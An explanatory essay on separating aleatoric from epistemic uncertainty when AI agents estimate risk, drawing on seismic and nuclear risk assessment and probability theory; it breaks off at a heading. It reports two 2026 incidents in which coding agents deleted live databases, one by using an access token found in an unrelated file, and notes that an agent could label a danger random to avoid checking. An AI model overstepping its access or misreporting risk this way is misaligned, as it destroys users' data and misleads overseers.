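# Separating randomness from ignorance when AI agents estimate their own risk

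## Two kinds of uncertainty in a risk estimate

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands or calling other software, to complete a task. Some of these actions can do damage, and people usually express the likelihood of damage as a probability. That probability can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. The outcome may depend on chance, like the roll of a die, or on a fact that is already settled but that nobody has checked. Statisticians call uncertainty aleatoric (engineers write "aleatory") when they attribute it to randomness, and epistemic when they attribute it to missing knowledge.

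Suppose an agent is about to run a database migration, a script that rebuilds a company's tables in a new format, and estimates a 1% chance of destroying the data. The risk might come from the network, if the connection drops without warning halfway through one run in a hundred and leaves the tables beyond repair. Or the network might be reliable, but the script empties the old tables and refills them from the latest backup, and the agent has not checked whether a backup exists. The agent thinks there is a 99% chance that one does, but if not, the script will destroy the data.

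In the backup version, the outcome depends only on whether somebody set up backups for this database, which was settled before the agent started. The agent could check that with one command, but it has no way to check whether the network will drop in the next five minutes.

### How both versions come to 1%

A failure rate is the long-run share of similar actions that end in failure. In the network version the rate is 1%, so about a hundred of ten thousand runs of the same migration on the same connection would destroy the data. In the backup version the rate is 0% if the backup exists and 100% if it doesn't, however often the agent repeats the migration. Since the agent cannot tell which rate applies, it has a distribution over rates, meaning a set of possible failure rates, each weighted by its plausibility.

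The average risk is the mean of that distribution, which is the sum of each possible rate multiplied by its weight. For the backup version, this gives 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. For the network version, a single rate has all the weight, so the sum is 1 × 0.01 = 0.01. The probability that this one migration destroys the data is therefore the same in both versions.

Most real cases involve both randomness and ignorance. Suppose the server runs one of two versions of a database driver. The newer version ruins 0.5% of migrations and the older one 5.5%, and the agent is 90% sure that the server has the newer one. The average risk is again 1%. Looking up the version would remove only part of the uncertainty, because the agent would then know whether the risk is 0.5% or 5.5%, but not whether this migration will be ruined.

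| Version of the case | Possible failure rates, with weights | Average risk | After the agent looks up the missing fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 1% (weight 100%) | 1% | No missing fact; still 1% |
| Driver | 0.5% (weight 90%), 5.5% (weight 10%) | 1% | 0.5% or 5.5% |
| Backup | 0% (weight 99%), 100% (weight 1%) | 1% | 0% or 100% |

An example in SSHAC's *Recommendations for PSHA* is structured like the driver case. SSHAC is the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, which two US government bodies and the power industry's research institute formed in 1993. PSHA is probabilistic seismic hazard analysis, which estimates how often earthquakes will shake a site beyond a given strength. In the example, an analyst judges that an event occurs on average either once in a hundred years, with weight 0.4, or once in a thousand, with weight 0.6. The chance of getting through *t* years without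 the event is e^(−0.01*t*) at the higher rate and e^(−0.001*t*) at the lower, so the average chance is 0.4e^(−0.01*t*) + 0.6e^(−0.001*t*). For a single year that is about 99.54%, which leaves a risk of 0.46%. The exponentials express the aleatory uncertainty, and the weights express the epistemic uncertainty. A footnote in the guidance describes aleatory uncertainties as frequencies and epistemic uncertainties as probabilities over frequencies that nobody knows for sure.

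### Telling randomness from ignorance

The common test is whether more information would reduce the uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate it by asking whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili might give even odds on both questions. A dictionary would settle the second, but even the best possible model of the coin gives only probabilities.

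SSHAC applies the test with a thought experiment. If analysts had thousands of years of earthquake records for a site, their epistemic uncertainty would fall to near zero, but the strongest shaking in the coming year would still be uncertain. Similarly, in the network version, an agent with a log of a million past migrations would know the 1% very precisely but still could not say how the next run will end.

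The two kinds of uncertainty can also be separated by what they belong to. In *Uncertainty Analysis in the 1996 Performance Assessment*, which concerns an underground nuclear waste store in New Mexico, Helton, Anderson and colleagues treat randomness as a property of the system and lack of knowledge as a property of the analysts. On this view, two agents facing the same database can rightly differ in their epistemic uncertainty if only one has looked at the backup settings. Psychologists find a related split in how people judge uncertainty. Fox and Ulkumen (2011), reviewing research on judgment and decision making, associate epistemic uncertainty with a single case and with confidence in one's own knowledge, and aleatory uncertainty with a class of possible outcomes and their relative frequency. In these terms, the agent with the unchecked backup has epistemic uncertainty about one database,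 while the agent on the bad network has aleatory uncertainty about runs of this kind.

The line between the two kinds is not always sharp, and some statisticians and engineers hold that it depends on the model in use. Agents illustrate the difficulty because they can act on the world they are uncertain about. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), which covers agents built on large language models (LLMs), counts noise in what an agent observes as aleatoric from the agent's current standpoint, but points out that the agent can sometimes reduce it, for instance by repeating a query to an unreliable service. The network version described here assumes that drops come without warning, so the agent cannot reduce its uncertainty this way. It could still copy the tables elsewhere before starting, which would lower the failure rate but would not reveal how the next run will go.

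### Who makes the estimate, and what hangs on it

An agent may estimate its own risk just before it acts, then go ahead, check something, ask the user, or refuse. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey of how language models use estimates of their own uncertainty, ranks the responses that researchers have built by sophistication. The simplest agents just abstain when their total uncertainty is high. More sophisticated agents look for the source of the uncertainty, which might be a gap in knowledge, a limit of ability or an ambiguous request. The most sophisticated have learned when asking the user a question will be useful later. The last two kinds of agent need to know more than the total amount of uncertainty.

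*Before Agents Decide* (2026) argues that an agent should judge whether its evidence is ready for a decision before it commits, and gather more if it is not. The paper borrows the idea of an epistemic action from cognitive science. This is an action meant to uncover information or make it easier to use, such as turning a whole Rubik's Cube in the hand to see its other faces without twisting any of its layers. Listing the backups is also an epistemic action.

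*Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) turns the choice into a rule with two scores. The first measures how much the agent's next action would change under different readings of what the user wants. If it exceeds a threshold, the agent asks the user. Otherwise, the agent uses the second score, which measures how unsure it remains about the next action once the goal is fixed. If that score is too high, the agent checks the environment, and if both are low, it acts. The unchecked backup should trigger a check. The bad network fits the rule less well, because an agent can be sure which command comes next while knowing that the command fails once in a hundred runs, and neither score measures that risk. The rule also doesn't include the option to refuse, so a known gamble that is too dangerous would need some other safeguard.

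Two accidents in 2026 resembled the backup version far more than the network one. In April, a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes rental-management software, was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a practice copy separate from the live system. According to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses*, the agent encountered a credential mismatch, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete what turned out to be the live database. The backups were on the same storage volume, so they were deleted too, all within nine seconds. The agent later wrote, "I guessed that deleting a staging volume would be scoped to staging only." OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss, though PC Gamer reported that the incident ended well because of the company that hosted the database.

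*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) retells a developer's account of the July accident, in which an agent gave a migration tool the address of the live database instead of a disposable one during work on the database's structure. The tool empties the database at that address before replaying old migrations, so all 22 tables lost their contents. Two of the tables disappeared entirely because the outdated migration files did not include them. Most of the data could be recovered from backups and other copies.

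An agent writes its explanation of a mistake after the event, so the explanation is weak evidence of what led to the action. The rest of the record does not depend on that explanation. Three facts were fixed and could have been checked before the command ran: what the token could delete, where the backups were and which database an address pointed to.

An evaluator, a person or body that judges how risky an agent is, makes a different estimate before the agent is deployed. This estimate covers thousands of future actions on systems that the evaluator may never see, and it is used to decide whether to release the agent and with what permissions. Some tests directly examine the choice between acting and abstaining. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) describes one of them, AgentAbstain, which consists of 263 paired tasks in 42 sandboxes, or sealed-off test environments.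 The agent should act in one task of each pair and abstain in the other, so an agent that always refuses fails half of the test, as does one that never refuses.

The two migrations would look different to an evaluator. If the sandbox reproduces the bad network, about 1% of repeated runs will fail. If the danger is a missing backup, the share of ruined databases mostly depends on how many databases without backups the evaluator included and whether the agent checks for a backup before running the script. If the agent logs only "1%", the evaluator can't tell which danger it meant or whether it checked for a backup. This information is also lost between agents. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* notes that an agent that accepts another agent's confident claim inherits the uncertainty behind it, often without knowing where that uncertainty came from.

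### Where the words come from

"Aleatory" comes from the Latin *alea*, a game of dice, and "epistemic" from the Greek word for knowledge. Both terms were used in the study of probability before anyone applied them to risk estimates. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) notes that they have been used to describe different views of probability from the period between Pascal, in the seventeenth century, and Laplace, who died in 1827. Citing the philosopher Ian Hacking's *The Emergence of Probability* (1975), it describes aleatory probability as the stable frequency of an event and epistemic probability as a degree of belief. According to *On Hacking's Emergence of Probability* (Shells and Pebbles, 2016), Hacking's work on an earlier book had left him dissatisfied that writers on statistics typically failed to distinguish the two.

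Engineers took up the distinction for practical reasons and for a while had no agreed names for it. *Classification of Aleatory Variability and Epistemic Uncertainty for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analyses*, a description of a seismology session, dates the wide use of both concepts in that field to the 1980s. In 1998, Helton and colleagues still listed several pairs of names for them: stochastic and subjective, type A and type B, irreducible and reducible, and variability and state of knowledge. SSHAC preferred "aleatory" and "epistemic" because each has only one meaning, whereas other authors had been calling the epistemic part simply "uncertainty", a word with many meanings. The risk literature also shifted the subject slightly, from Hacking's two senses of the word "probability" to two components of one estimate, which an analyst could separate and add up.

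According to Gruber and colleagues, machine-learning researchers adopted the engineers' version between about 2014 and 2017. They did so partly because neural networks often fail on particular images while assigning high confidence to their answers, according to Hüllermeier and Waegeman. In engineering, "epistemic" had covered any knowledge about how a system behaves, including expert opinion and variables that nobody had yet measured. Many machine-learning researchers came to use it more narrowly, for uncertainty about a model's parameters, which more training data would reduce. They try to detect this uncertainty with ensembles, which are several models trained for the same task. The narrower meaning leaves out an agent's uncertainty about facts such as whether a particular company backed up its database last night, which more training data would not resolve.

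Papers on agents have since changed the meanings of these words again. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* calls uncertainty about what the user wants "aleatoric". A single question to the user would remove that uncertainty, so it is epistemic by the older definition. Readers of work on agents therefore have to check which sense of either word is meant. Here, epistemic uncertainty keeps its broad sense and includes any missing fact, whether about the user, the database or the agent itself.

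### The same number, and perhaps the same decision

There is a respectable case that the distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty should not affect what anyone does. The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, from a panel's review of SSHAC's guidance, uses the example of a bet on a coin. The uncertainty is all aleatory before the toss and all epistemic afterward, while the coin is still covered, yet a rational person's attitude to the bet should not change. Likewise, if the company's data are worth $100,000 and the agent must either run the migration at once or drop it for good, the expected loss from running it is $1,000 with either the bad network or the unchecked backup.

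That comparison depends on the agents having to act at once. If they don't, the same average risk may call for different decisions. Hüllermeier and Waegeman grant that the source of an agent's uncertainty may be irrelevant when it is forced to decide, but note that it can often refuse, delay, or act to reduce the uncertainty. The agent with the unchecked backup can find out in a few seconds whether its risk is 0% or 100%, while the agent on the bad network still faces a 1% risk even if it waits all day. An evaluator also has to worry that a single wrong belief about backups could apply to every database an agent touches.

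## Is randomness a fact about the world or about the model?

People mean different things when they attribute an uncertainty to randomness. Sometimes they mean physical chance, where even the laws of nature and the complete prior state of the world do not determine the outcome. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) uses this sort of language when it contrasts lack of knowledge with "inherent randomness".

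Machine-learning researchers more often define aleatoric uncertainty as uncertainty that more data could not remove. This definition is about what an observer could learn and does not require nature itself to be random.

In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, the structural engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) proposed a looser distinction. They call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeller foresees no such possibility. Modellers can then use "aleatory" to tell each other which uncertainties they do not plan to reduce.

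### Six test cases

| Uncertain matter | Is it physical chance? | Could further data remove it? | Would a modeller plan to reduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a radioactive atom decays in the next hour | Yes, on the usual reading of quantum mechanics | No | No |
| The next roll of a die | No, or only very slightly | Past rolls would not; precise measurements of the throw might | A casino would not; a cheat would |
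| Whether a strong earthquake strikes a site next year | Probably not for the most part | Not with present instruments | It depends on how the model represents faults |
| A setting in an unread configuration file | No | Yes | Yes, with permission to read the file |
| A digit of pi that nobody has computed | No | No data are needed, only computation | Only if the digit is worth the computer time |
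| A language model's next sampled output | No, once the random seed is fixed | Past outputs would not; the seed would | A developer hunting a bug would; most users would not |

Physicists can predict very accurately what share of a lump of radioactive material will decay in an hour, but as far as anyone knows, nothing about a single atom reveals when it will decay. Dice and coins are different because they move according to ordinary mechanics. Hüllermeier and Waegeman allow for this when they write that no additional information can reduce the randomness of a coin flip "except Laplace's demon", an imaginary being that knows the position and motion of every particle. With that exception, they concede that the coin flip is not a case of physical chance. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) states explicitly that for someone who knew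 the full physical state of the coin, the aleatoric uncertainty would have become epistemic.

Whether uncertainty about earthquakes counts as randomness or ignorance can depend on the model, even when knowledge of the ground stays the same. The National Academies panel that reviewed SSHAC's seismic guidance compared two models of the same site. In one, earthquakes occur at random over an area at a steady average rate. The other contains an uncertain number of faults, each with an uncertain position, orientation and state of stress. Since geologists know little about such faults, both models give about the same average hazard, but in the fault model, much more of the uncertainty comes from ignorance. *Transfer of aleatory to epistemic uncertainty within earthquake ground motion prediction* (Douglas, 2017) illustrates a similar shift, in which variability that analysts had counted as aleatory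 becomes epistemic as methods for predicting ground shaking become more sophisticated.

The data-based definition misclassifies uncertainty about the digit of pi. Taken literally, it makes this uncertainty aleatoric because no observation of the world can reduce it, even though mathematics fully determines the digit. The obvious fix is to count computation as a way of reducing uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory also handles this case badly, because it assigns every mathematical truth a probability of 1 and so cannot represent the view of someone who sensibly gives each possible digit a probability of one tenth.

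Sampling output from a language model looks more like rolling dice. The model computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, and a program picks one using a pseudorandom number generator, an algorithm whose results look random but follow entirely from a starting number called the seed. Anyone with the model, the prompt and the seed can reproduce the output if the hardware repeats its arithmetic exactly, but without the seed, even a million earlier outputs wouldn't be enough to know the next one.

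Only the atom clearly passes the test of physical chance. The bad network from the migration example probably doesn't, since congestion, failing hardware and restarting routers all have causes. A strict physicist would therefore call both versions of the 1% risk epistemic, and the definition would do little to separate them.

### Chance as a guide to belief

Suppose that physical chances do exist. The philosopher David Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), described how they should govern belief, in a rule he called the Principal Principle. Someone who knows that an event has chance *x* should believe in it to degree *x*. In symbols:

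Cr(*A* | ch(*A*) = *x* and *E*) = *x*

Here Cr is a reasonable person's degree of belief, ch is the chance, and *E* is any other admissible evidence, meaning evidence that bears on the event only through its chance. If an atom has a 30% chance of decaying within the hour, records of other atoms should not move anyone's belief away from 30%. A detector click is inadmissible because it shows that the atom has decayed, so it should change that belief.

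Chances in Lewis's sense also change over time. Before the atom decays the chance is 30%, and afterward it is 100%, although someone who has not looked at the detector may reasonably keep their estimate at 30%.

Under the rule, a person who doesn't know the chance should average the possible chances, as in the driver version of the migration. But Lewis would not have called the driver's 0.5% a chance in a deterministic world, because he held that all chances are 0 or 1 if the past and the laws of nature fix every outcome. Barry Loewer and other philosophers disagree. They argue that the probabilities of statistical mechanics, the physics of very large numbers of particles, are objective even if each particle follows deterministic laws. If they are right, dice and networks may involve real chances even in a deterministic world.

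### Reasoning as if there were a rate

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti denied that objective chances exist at all, and in the 1930s he showed that people could keep talking about unknown rates without them. Take a series of trials that each end in yes or no, such as migrations that fail or succeed. An observer may think that the order doesn't matter, so that one failure followed by two successes is exactly as probable as two successes followed by one failure. If the observer would say the same of a series of any length, then the probability of a particular sequence of *n* trials with *k* failures must have this form:

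P(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = ∫₀¹ *θ*ᵏ(1 − *θ*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ d*F*(*θ*)

The symbol *θ* stands for a possible failure rate between 0 and 1, and *F* describes how much weight the observer gives to each rate. Someone who believed that one fixed, unknown rate governed every trial, and that the trials were otherwise independent, would calculate the right-hand side. De Finetti's observer needn't believe this, because treating the order of the outcomes as irrelevant is enough to make the observer reason as if there were an unknown rate.

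The condition about length matters. Suppose a hat holds one red and one black ticket, and someone draws both. The order is irrelevant, and each draw has an even chance of being red, but two reds are impossible. No set of weighted rates gives that result, because ruling out two reds requires putting all the weight on a rate of zero, and then red would never come up.

The distribution over rates in the migration example can be read in de Finetti's way, as a description of how an agent would learn. The agent starts out 10% sure that the server has the older driver, which ruins 5.5% of migrations. After one ruined migration, Bayes' rule raises that figure to 55%, and the risk for the next migration goes from 1% to 3.25%. On the bad network all the weight is on a single rate, so a ruined run leaves the next risk at 1%. Someone who thinks that all probability is opinion can therefore still separate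 the two cases, by how far each opinion would move after a failure. (The same movement makes failures from shared ignorance come together.)

SSHAC cited de Finetti's theorem as a theoretical basis for separating aleatory from epistemic uncertainty, but the National Academies panel rejected the argument. The panel pointed out that the theorem gives a way to combine the two, but no way to separate them in practice and no rule for making decisions. This objection seems right, because the theorem guarantees that some *F* represents the observer's opinions but doesn't determine what those opinions should be or which trials to group together. The panel concluded that classifying seismic uncertainty is ambiguous unless one accepts that all uncertainty is fundamentally epistemic.

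### Jaynes's charge and the reply

The physicist Edwin Jaynes thought that people who call a process random mistake a fact about their own knowledge for a fact about the world. He called this the mind projection fallacy. His book *Probability Theory* (2003) explains how to cheat at tossing coins and dice. A person who controls the throw well enough can control the result, so the probability of heads cannot be a property of the coin alone. Jaynes suspected quantum physicists of the same fallacy.

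He has a strong case on coins, dice and unread files, but it doesn't show that all probabilities express ignorance. Whether nature also contains objective chance is an empirical question, and no argument about the meaning of "probability" can answer it. Experiments on entangled particles have ruled out, under standard assumptions, any theory in which local hidden facts determine each measurement result in advance. The question remains open because two deterministic accounts of quantum mechanics are consistent with those experiments. In Bohmian mechanics, distant particles influence each other instantly, and in the many-worlds interpretation every outcome happens somewhere.

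*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) accepts that for many practical sources of uncertainty, the split between randomness and ignorance depends on the chosen model, but argues that this view has clear limits in fundamental physics. It concludes that the aleatoric category mixes two different kinds of uncertainty: one that is irreducible in practice, relative to a model, and one that is fundamentally irreducible according to the underlying theory. Nearly everything that can go wrong with a database migration is of the first kind, where Jaynes's objection is strongest, so the rest of the dispute is about what "irreducible" means in practice.

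### Which data, and what else besides data?

Hüllermeier and Waegeman ask what "reducible" means. In their example, a learner tries to sort points into two classes using one measurement, and the classes overlap. More examples of the same measurement won't separate them, so the uncertainty in the overlap is aleatoric. Adding a second measurement separates the classes completely, but the learner then has a more complicated model to fit and needs more examples to fit it. For a migration agent, the first measurement might be the size of a table and the second the version of the driver. Hüllermeier and Waegeman conclude that the two kinds of uncertainty depend on the setting in which the learner works.

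*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that no classification can satisfy both the standard measure of epistemic uncertainty and its common definition, which is the part of uncertainty that more training data would remove. Suppose a fair coin has been tossed and hidden, and there are two places to collect data. At the first, every observation is a random yes or no unrelated to the coin. At the second, every observation reveals how the coin landed. A learner trains only at the first place and must then predict an observation at the second. However much it trains, its uncertainty stays at one full bit, the same as for a fair coin toss. The standard measure counts all of this uncertainty as epistemic, because someone who knew how the coin landed would have none. But more training data doesn't reduce it, so it doesn't fit the common definition.

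An unread configuration file is much like Young's coin. An agent could study logs from a million other servers without learning whether this company turned its backups on, and then find out from one line of the file. Young divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data would reduce and a part that requires data from somewhere else. In intermediate cases, a small share of the ordinary data is informative, and the number of examples the learner needs is inversely proportional to that share. If one log entry in ten thousand were informative, the learner would need on the order of ten thousand entries before its uncertainty fell much.

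Another of Young's examples shows that new information can change the type of an uncertainty without changing its amount. In everyday terms, two fair coins lie under two cups, and someone wants to know how the left one landed. Looking at the right coin would not help. Then a truthful friend says that the coins match. The left coin is still equally likely to be heads or tails, but looking at the right coin would now reveal which. Relative to the right coin, the uncertainty about the left coin has changed from entirely aleatoric to entirely epistemic.

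A larger model can sometimes reduce uncertainty that more data cannot. In *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) trained models on an artificial problem in which they knew the true probabilities and the boundary between the two classes was curved. Neural networks with only one or two hidden units, the internal nodes that let a network represent complicated shapes, could not follow the curve and stayed more uncertain than the true probabilities warranted, even with 20,000 examples. Since more data would not have helped, an observer could easily have blamed noise in the data, but the excess uncertainty disappeared when the researchers added hidden units. In a related experiment, a network that had seen few examples was overconfident, and more data made it less certain and more accurate. Alamri and colleagues conclude that uncertainty is reducible only with respect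 to a stated resource, such as data, computation or a more capable model.

Researchers disagree about whether to keep the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic". In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), Bickford Smith and colleagues argue for replacing them because two categories cannot express everything researchers need. They propose starting from the decision at hand and stating how new data will arise. Alamri and colleagues summarise a 2026 defence of the distinction by Sale and colleagues, who reply that such criticism applies to particular formulas and unstated assumptions, and that the distinction is sound once somebody has specified what may change. Both sides require a statement of what could change before anyone calls an uncertainty irreducible, so they disagree mostly about whether two terms are enough.

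### The modeller's label

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen concluded from this dependence on the model that the labels are useful in practice. If the labels mark which uncertainty a modeller could reduce, they show where further work might help, whether or not the world is truly random. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) likewise describes the boundary as a decision about where to stop refining a model.

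Some engineers think the difference is more than a label. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* holds that the two uncertainties have different sources and different meanings, even though they usually occur together. Its example is the wind load on a building. The wind is aleatory, but engineers estimate its long-term statistics from limited records, so their description of its randomness also reflects some ignorance. Someone who considers the distinction a modeling label can accept all of this and add that a finer weather model would again change the boundary between the two.

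A label that depends on plans is also easy for agents to abuse, which is a more serious problem. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen classified uncertainty by whether the modeller can foresee reducing it, but later authors often describe their view as depending on whether the modeller intends to reduce it, which is a weaker test. An agent in a hurry could decide not to look for a backup and then truthfully report the danger as aleatoric, since it has no plan to find out whether one exists. The original wording rules this out, because the agent can see how to find out.

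No label can be applied to a risk the modeller never thought of. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* adds a category, ontological uncertainty, for doubt about whether the model has the right variables. But an agent that has never considered whether a script might empty the tables before refilling them has no estimate of that risk to classify.

### When the chatbot can ask a question

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue in *Position* that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are harder to tell apart in agents than in fixed models. In one of their examples, a user asks a chatbot when the first Harry Potter film came out. The answer depends on the country, which the user has not named. If the chatbot must answer from the conversation so far, it has no way to work out which country the user meant, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. But if it can ask the user, the uncertainty is epistemic.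 They find both readings equally defensible.

Kirchhof and colleagues then apply an argument that Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen had made about engineering models. The uncertainty counts as epistemic while the chatbot intends to keep asking questions. It becomes aleatoric when the chatbot decides to stop, and epistemic again if the chatbot later thinks of another useful question. They conclude that dividing uncertainty into these two kinds does not suit agents that talk to people and look things up. To show that the problem is common, they cite a finding that 56% of the test questions in a well-known set of Google queries were ambiguous.

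The argument works against anyone who calls an uncertainty irreducible without mentioning a time or the available actions, but it doesn't show that the uncertainty itself is unstable. When a coin lands, a matter of chance (or something close to it) becomes a settled fact. When the chatbot decides to stop asking, the film's release dates and what the user meant stay the same, and the user could still answer the question. Sometimes, as Kirchhof and colleagues note, the user doesn't know the missing detail either, so asking would not help, but that is true whatever the chatbot decides.

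Kirchhof and colleagues do not want to abolish the terms. They agree that "aleatoric" and "epistemic" quickly convey the rough intention behind a method, and that the distinction still matters in training, particularly when a developer chooses which new examples a model should learn from. They ask researchers who use the words to say exactly what they mean and what they want the estimate for. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a version of the argument published in ICLR Blogposts, suggests speaking of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties in the plural, because each word has many meanings, some of which lead to numerical measures that contradict each other.

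### Reducible by whom, by when and at what cost

If "reducible" always means reducible by someone, by some date, with some amount of effort, then the word no longer divides all uncertainty into two permanent classes. Whether uncertainty is reducible depends on the agent, just as whether a place is within walking distance depends on the walker, but claims about it can still be true or false. For example, an agent either can or can't find out within five seconds, using permissions it already has, whether a backup exists, and it doesn't change that by calling the danger random.

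Different observers can therefore classify the same unknown fact differently, and each can be right. An agent with access to the server can look for the backup, and an agent without access may be able to ask someone who has it. An evaluator testing the agent three months before its release has nobody to ask, because some of the databases it will work on don't exist yet. The evaluator has to treat missing backups as something that occurs in a certain share of databases, much as an insurer treats house fires, even though the agent that later opens one of those databases can check whether it has a backup.

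The time and money needed to get information matter as much as access to it. A network engineer with a month to spare might trace the dropped connections to a failing router, and part of what the agent called randomness would turn out to be a repairable fault. An agent that has to finish the migration in the next ten minutes cannot do that, so it reasonably treats the drops as chance. On the usual reading of quantum mechanics, no amount of time or money would improve a prediction of when a radioactive atom will decay. Earthquakes lie somewhere in between. Geologists can map more faults and lengthen their records, but an exact forecast might require measuring the stress throughout a large volume of rock, and the owner of a power plant has to decide how strong to build it long before anyone could do that.

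## How nuclear and earthquake risk assessment separates the two

Nuclear engineers have to estimate the chance of accidents, such as meltdowns, that have hardly ever happened. They estimate it from smaller failures, such as pumps that stop or valves that stick, for which they have better records. This method is called probabilistic risk assessment, or PRA.

A PRA starts with an initiating event, such as the loss of power from the grid, and traces what could follow. The backup generators may start or fail, and if they fail, the staff may or may not restore power before the batteries run out. Each path through these possibilities is an accident sequence. Suppose a plant loses grid power once in 20 years on average, all its generators fail in one of every thousand such losses, and in a fifth of those cases nobody restores power in time. The frequency of this sequence is then 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.2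 = 0.00001 per year, or once in 100,000 years. Analysts also record the sequence's consequences, such as melted fuel or escaped radiation, and do the same for many other sequences.

The branching paths express aleatory uncertainty, since even a perfect PRA could not predict the year in which the generators will fail. The epistemic uncertainty is about whether the PRA itself is correct. The plant may actually lose grid power once in 10 years, or the analysts may have missed a sequence.

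### Probability of frequency

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, worked out a way to show both kinds of uncertainty in one picture. They began with three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what would the consequences be? The answer is a list of triplets:

*R* = {⟨*s*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ⟩}, *i* = 1, 2, …, *N*

Here *s* is a scenario, *p* its probability and *x* the damage it causes. An analyst can sort the scenarios by damage and add up the probabilities, starting from the worst. The result is a risk curve, which shows the probability of at least a given amount of damage for each amount. Kaplan and Garrick preferred the curve to the common formula "probability times consequence" because the formula can give a rare catastrophe and a frequent mishap the same score.

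People who see a risk curve tend to ask how confident the analyst is in it, which is an odd question if the curve already expresses that confidence. Kaplan and Garrick made sense of the question by separating two things that people call probability. They used "frequency" for the result of repeated trials, real or imagined, and "probability" for a measure of what somebody knows. A person who gives an event a probability of 0.632 is as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower from a well-mixed basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000.

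A coin illustrates how randomness and ignorance fit together. A person can give the probability of heads on the next toss as one number, but to predict the share of heads in 10,000 tosses, they need a curve that shows how plausible each possible share is.

Kaplan and Garrick called this approach "probability of frequency". The curve is a distribution over rates, like the agent's weights for the two database drivers. Its mean is the probability of heads on the next toss.

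They then applied the same idea to the risk curve. If a plant could be run millions of times, recording how often damage reached each level would produce a single curve. Nobody knows in advance which curve that would be, so the analyst draws a family of curves and attaches a percentile to each. If the 90th-percentile curve shows a frequency of once in 10,000 years for some level of damage, the analyst is 90% confident that damage that bad or worse happens no more often than that.

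Kaplan and Garrick also included a category for scenarios that nobody has thought of. None of these scenarios can have happened yet, because analysts would have listed any that had, and analysts can use Bayes' theorem to estimate their probability from that record. But the record is only weak evidence against rare accidents. If an unlisted accident happened once in 100 reactor-years on average, the chance of 1,000 reactor-years without one would be about 1 in 22,000. If it happened once in 10,000 reactor-years, the chance would be 90%.

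### Nested simulation, step by step

Analysts usually compute the family of curves with two loops, one inside the other. Jyrkama and Pandey (2015), in *Quantifying the Contribution of Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainties*, describe the standard approach, which for a whole plant would work like this:

1. In the outer loop, the computer draws one value for each uncertain rate, using the weights that the analysts gave to the possible values.
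2. In the inner loop, it keeps those rates fixed and simulates many years of operation, with breakdowns and other chance events occurring at those rates.
3. It counts how often each level of damage occurred, which gives one risk curve.
4. It returns to the outer loop, draws new rates and runs the inner loop again.
5. After hundreds or thousands of passes, it averages the curves to find the mean and ranks them to find the percentiles.

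The three versions of the database migration are simple enough to work out by hand. There is only one kind of damage, so each pass gives a single failure rate instead of a curve.

| Version of the case | Failure rates in 1,000 passes | Mean | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 1% every time | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Driver | 0.5% in about 900, 5.5% in about 100 | 1% | 0.5% | 5.5% |
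| Backup | 0% in about 990, 100% in about 10 | 1% | 0% | 0% |

The versions have the same mean rate, but the spread of the rates differs. A percentile can also fail to reflect a danger at all. The agent with the unchecked backup is 99% sure that the failure rate is zero, so even the 95th percentile is zero.

The separation depends on keeping the driver version fixed throughout each inner loop. If the computer drew a new version for every simulated migration, about 1% of the migrations would still fail, but the analyst could not see that the risk came from two different rates. The inner loop also has to be long enough. With only 100 migrations per pass, the network version would seem to fail 0% of the time on some passes and 2% or 3% on others, and an analyst could mistake this noise for ignorance. In one of Jyrkama and Pandey's examples, lengthening the inner loop from 50 trials to 10,000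 reduced the overall uncertainty, and most of the rest came from the unknown rates.

### When the median passes and the mean fails

Suppose analysts are unsure how often a reactor will suffer a certain accident. They think the rate could be 1 in 100,000 per year, with weight 0.25, 1 in 10,000, with weight 0.5, or 1 in 1,000, with weight 0.25. The median is the middle rate, 0.0001. The mean is:

0.25 × 0.00001 + 0.5 × 0.0001 + 0.25 × 0.001 = 0.0003025

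If the safety limit is 0.0002 per year, the reactor's median risk estimate is within the limit but the mean exceeds it. This can happen even when the analysts agree on all the facts.

The mean is high because the worst rate contributes about 83% of it, despite having only a quarter of the weight. If new evidence led the analysts to lower that weight to 0.1 and raise the weight of the middle rate to 0.65, the mean would fall to about 0.00017 and the reactor would pass, but the median would not change. A regulator who uses the mean therefore has to examine closely the weight the analysts give to the worst plausible rate. Analysts disagree about whether the mean or a percentile should decide such cases, but a regulator has to choose one.

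### What the US nuclear regulator asks for

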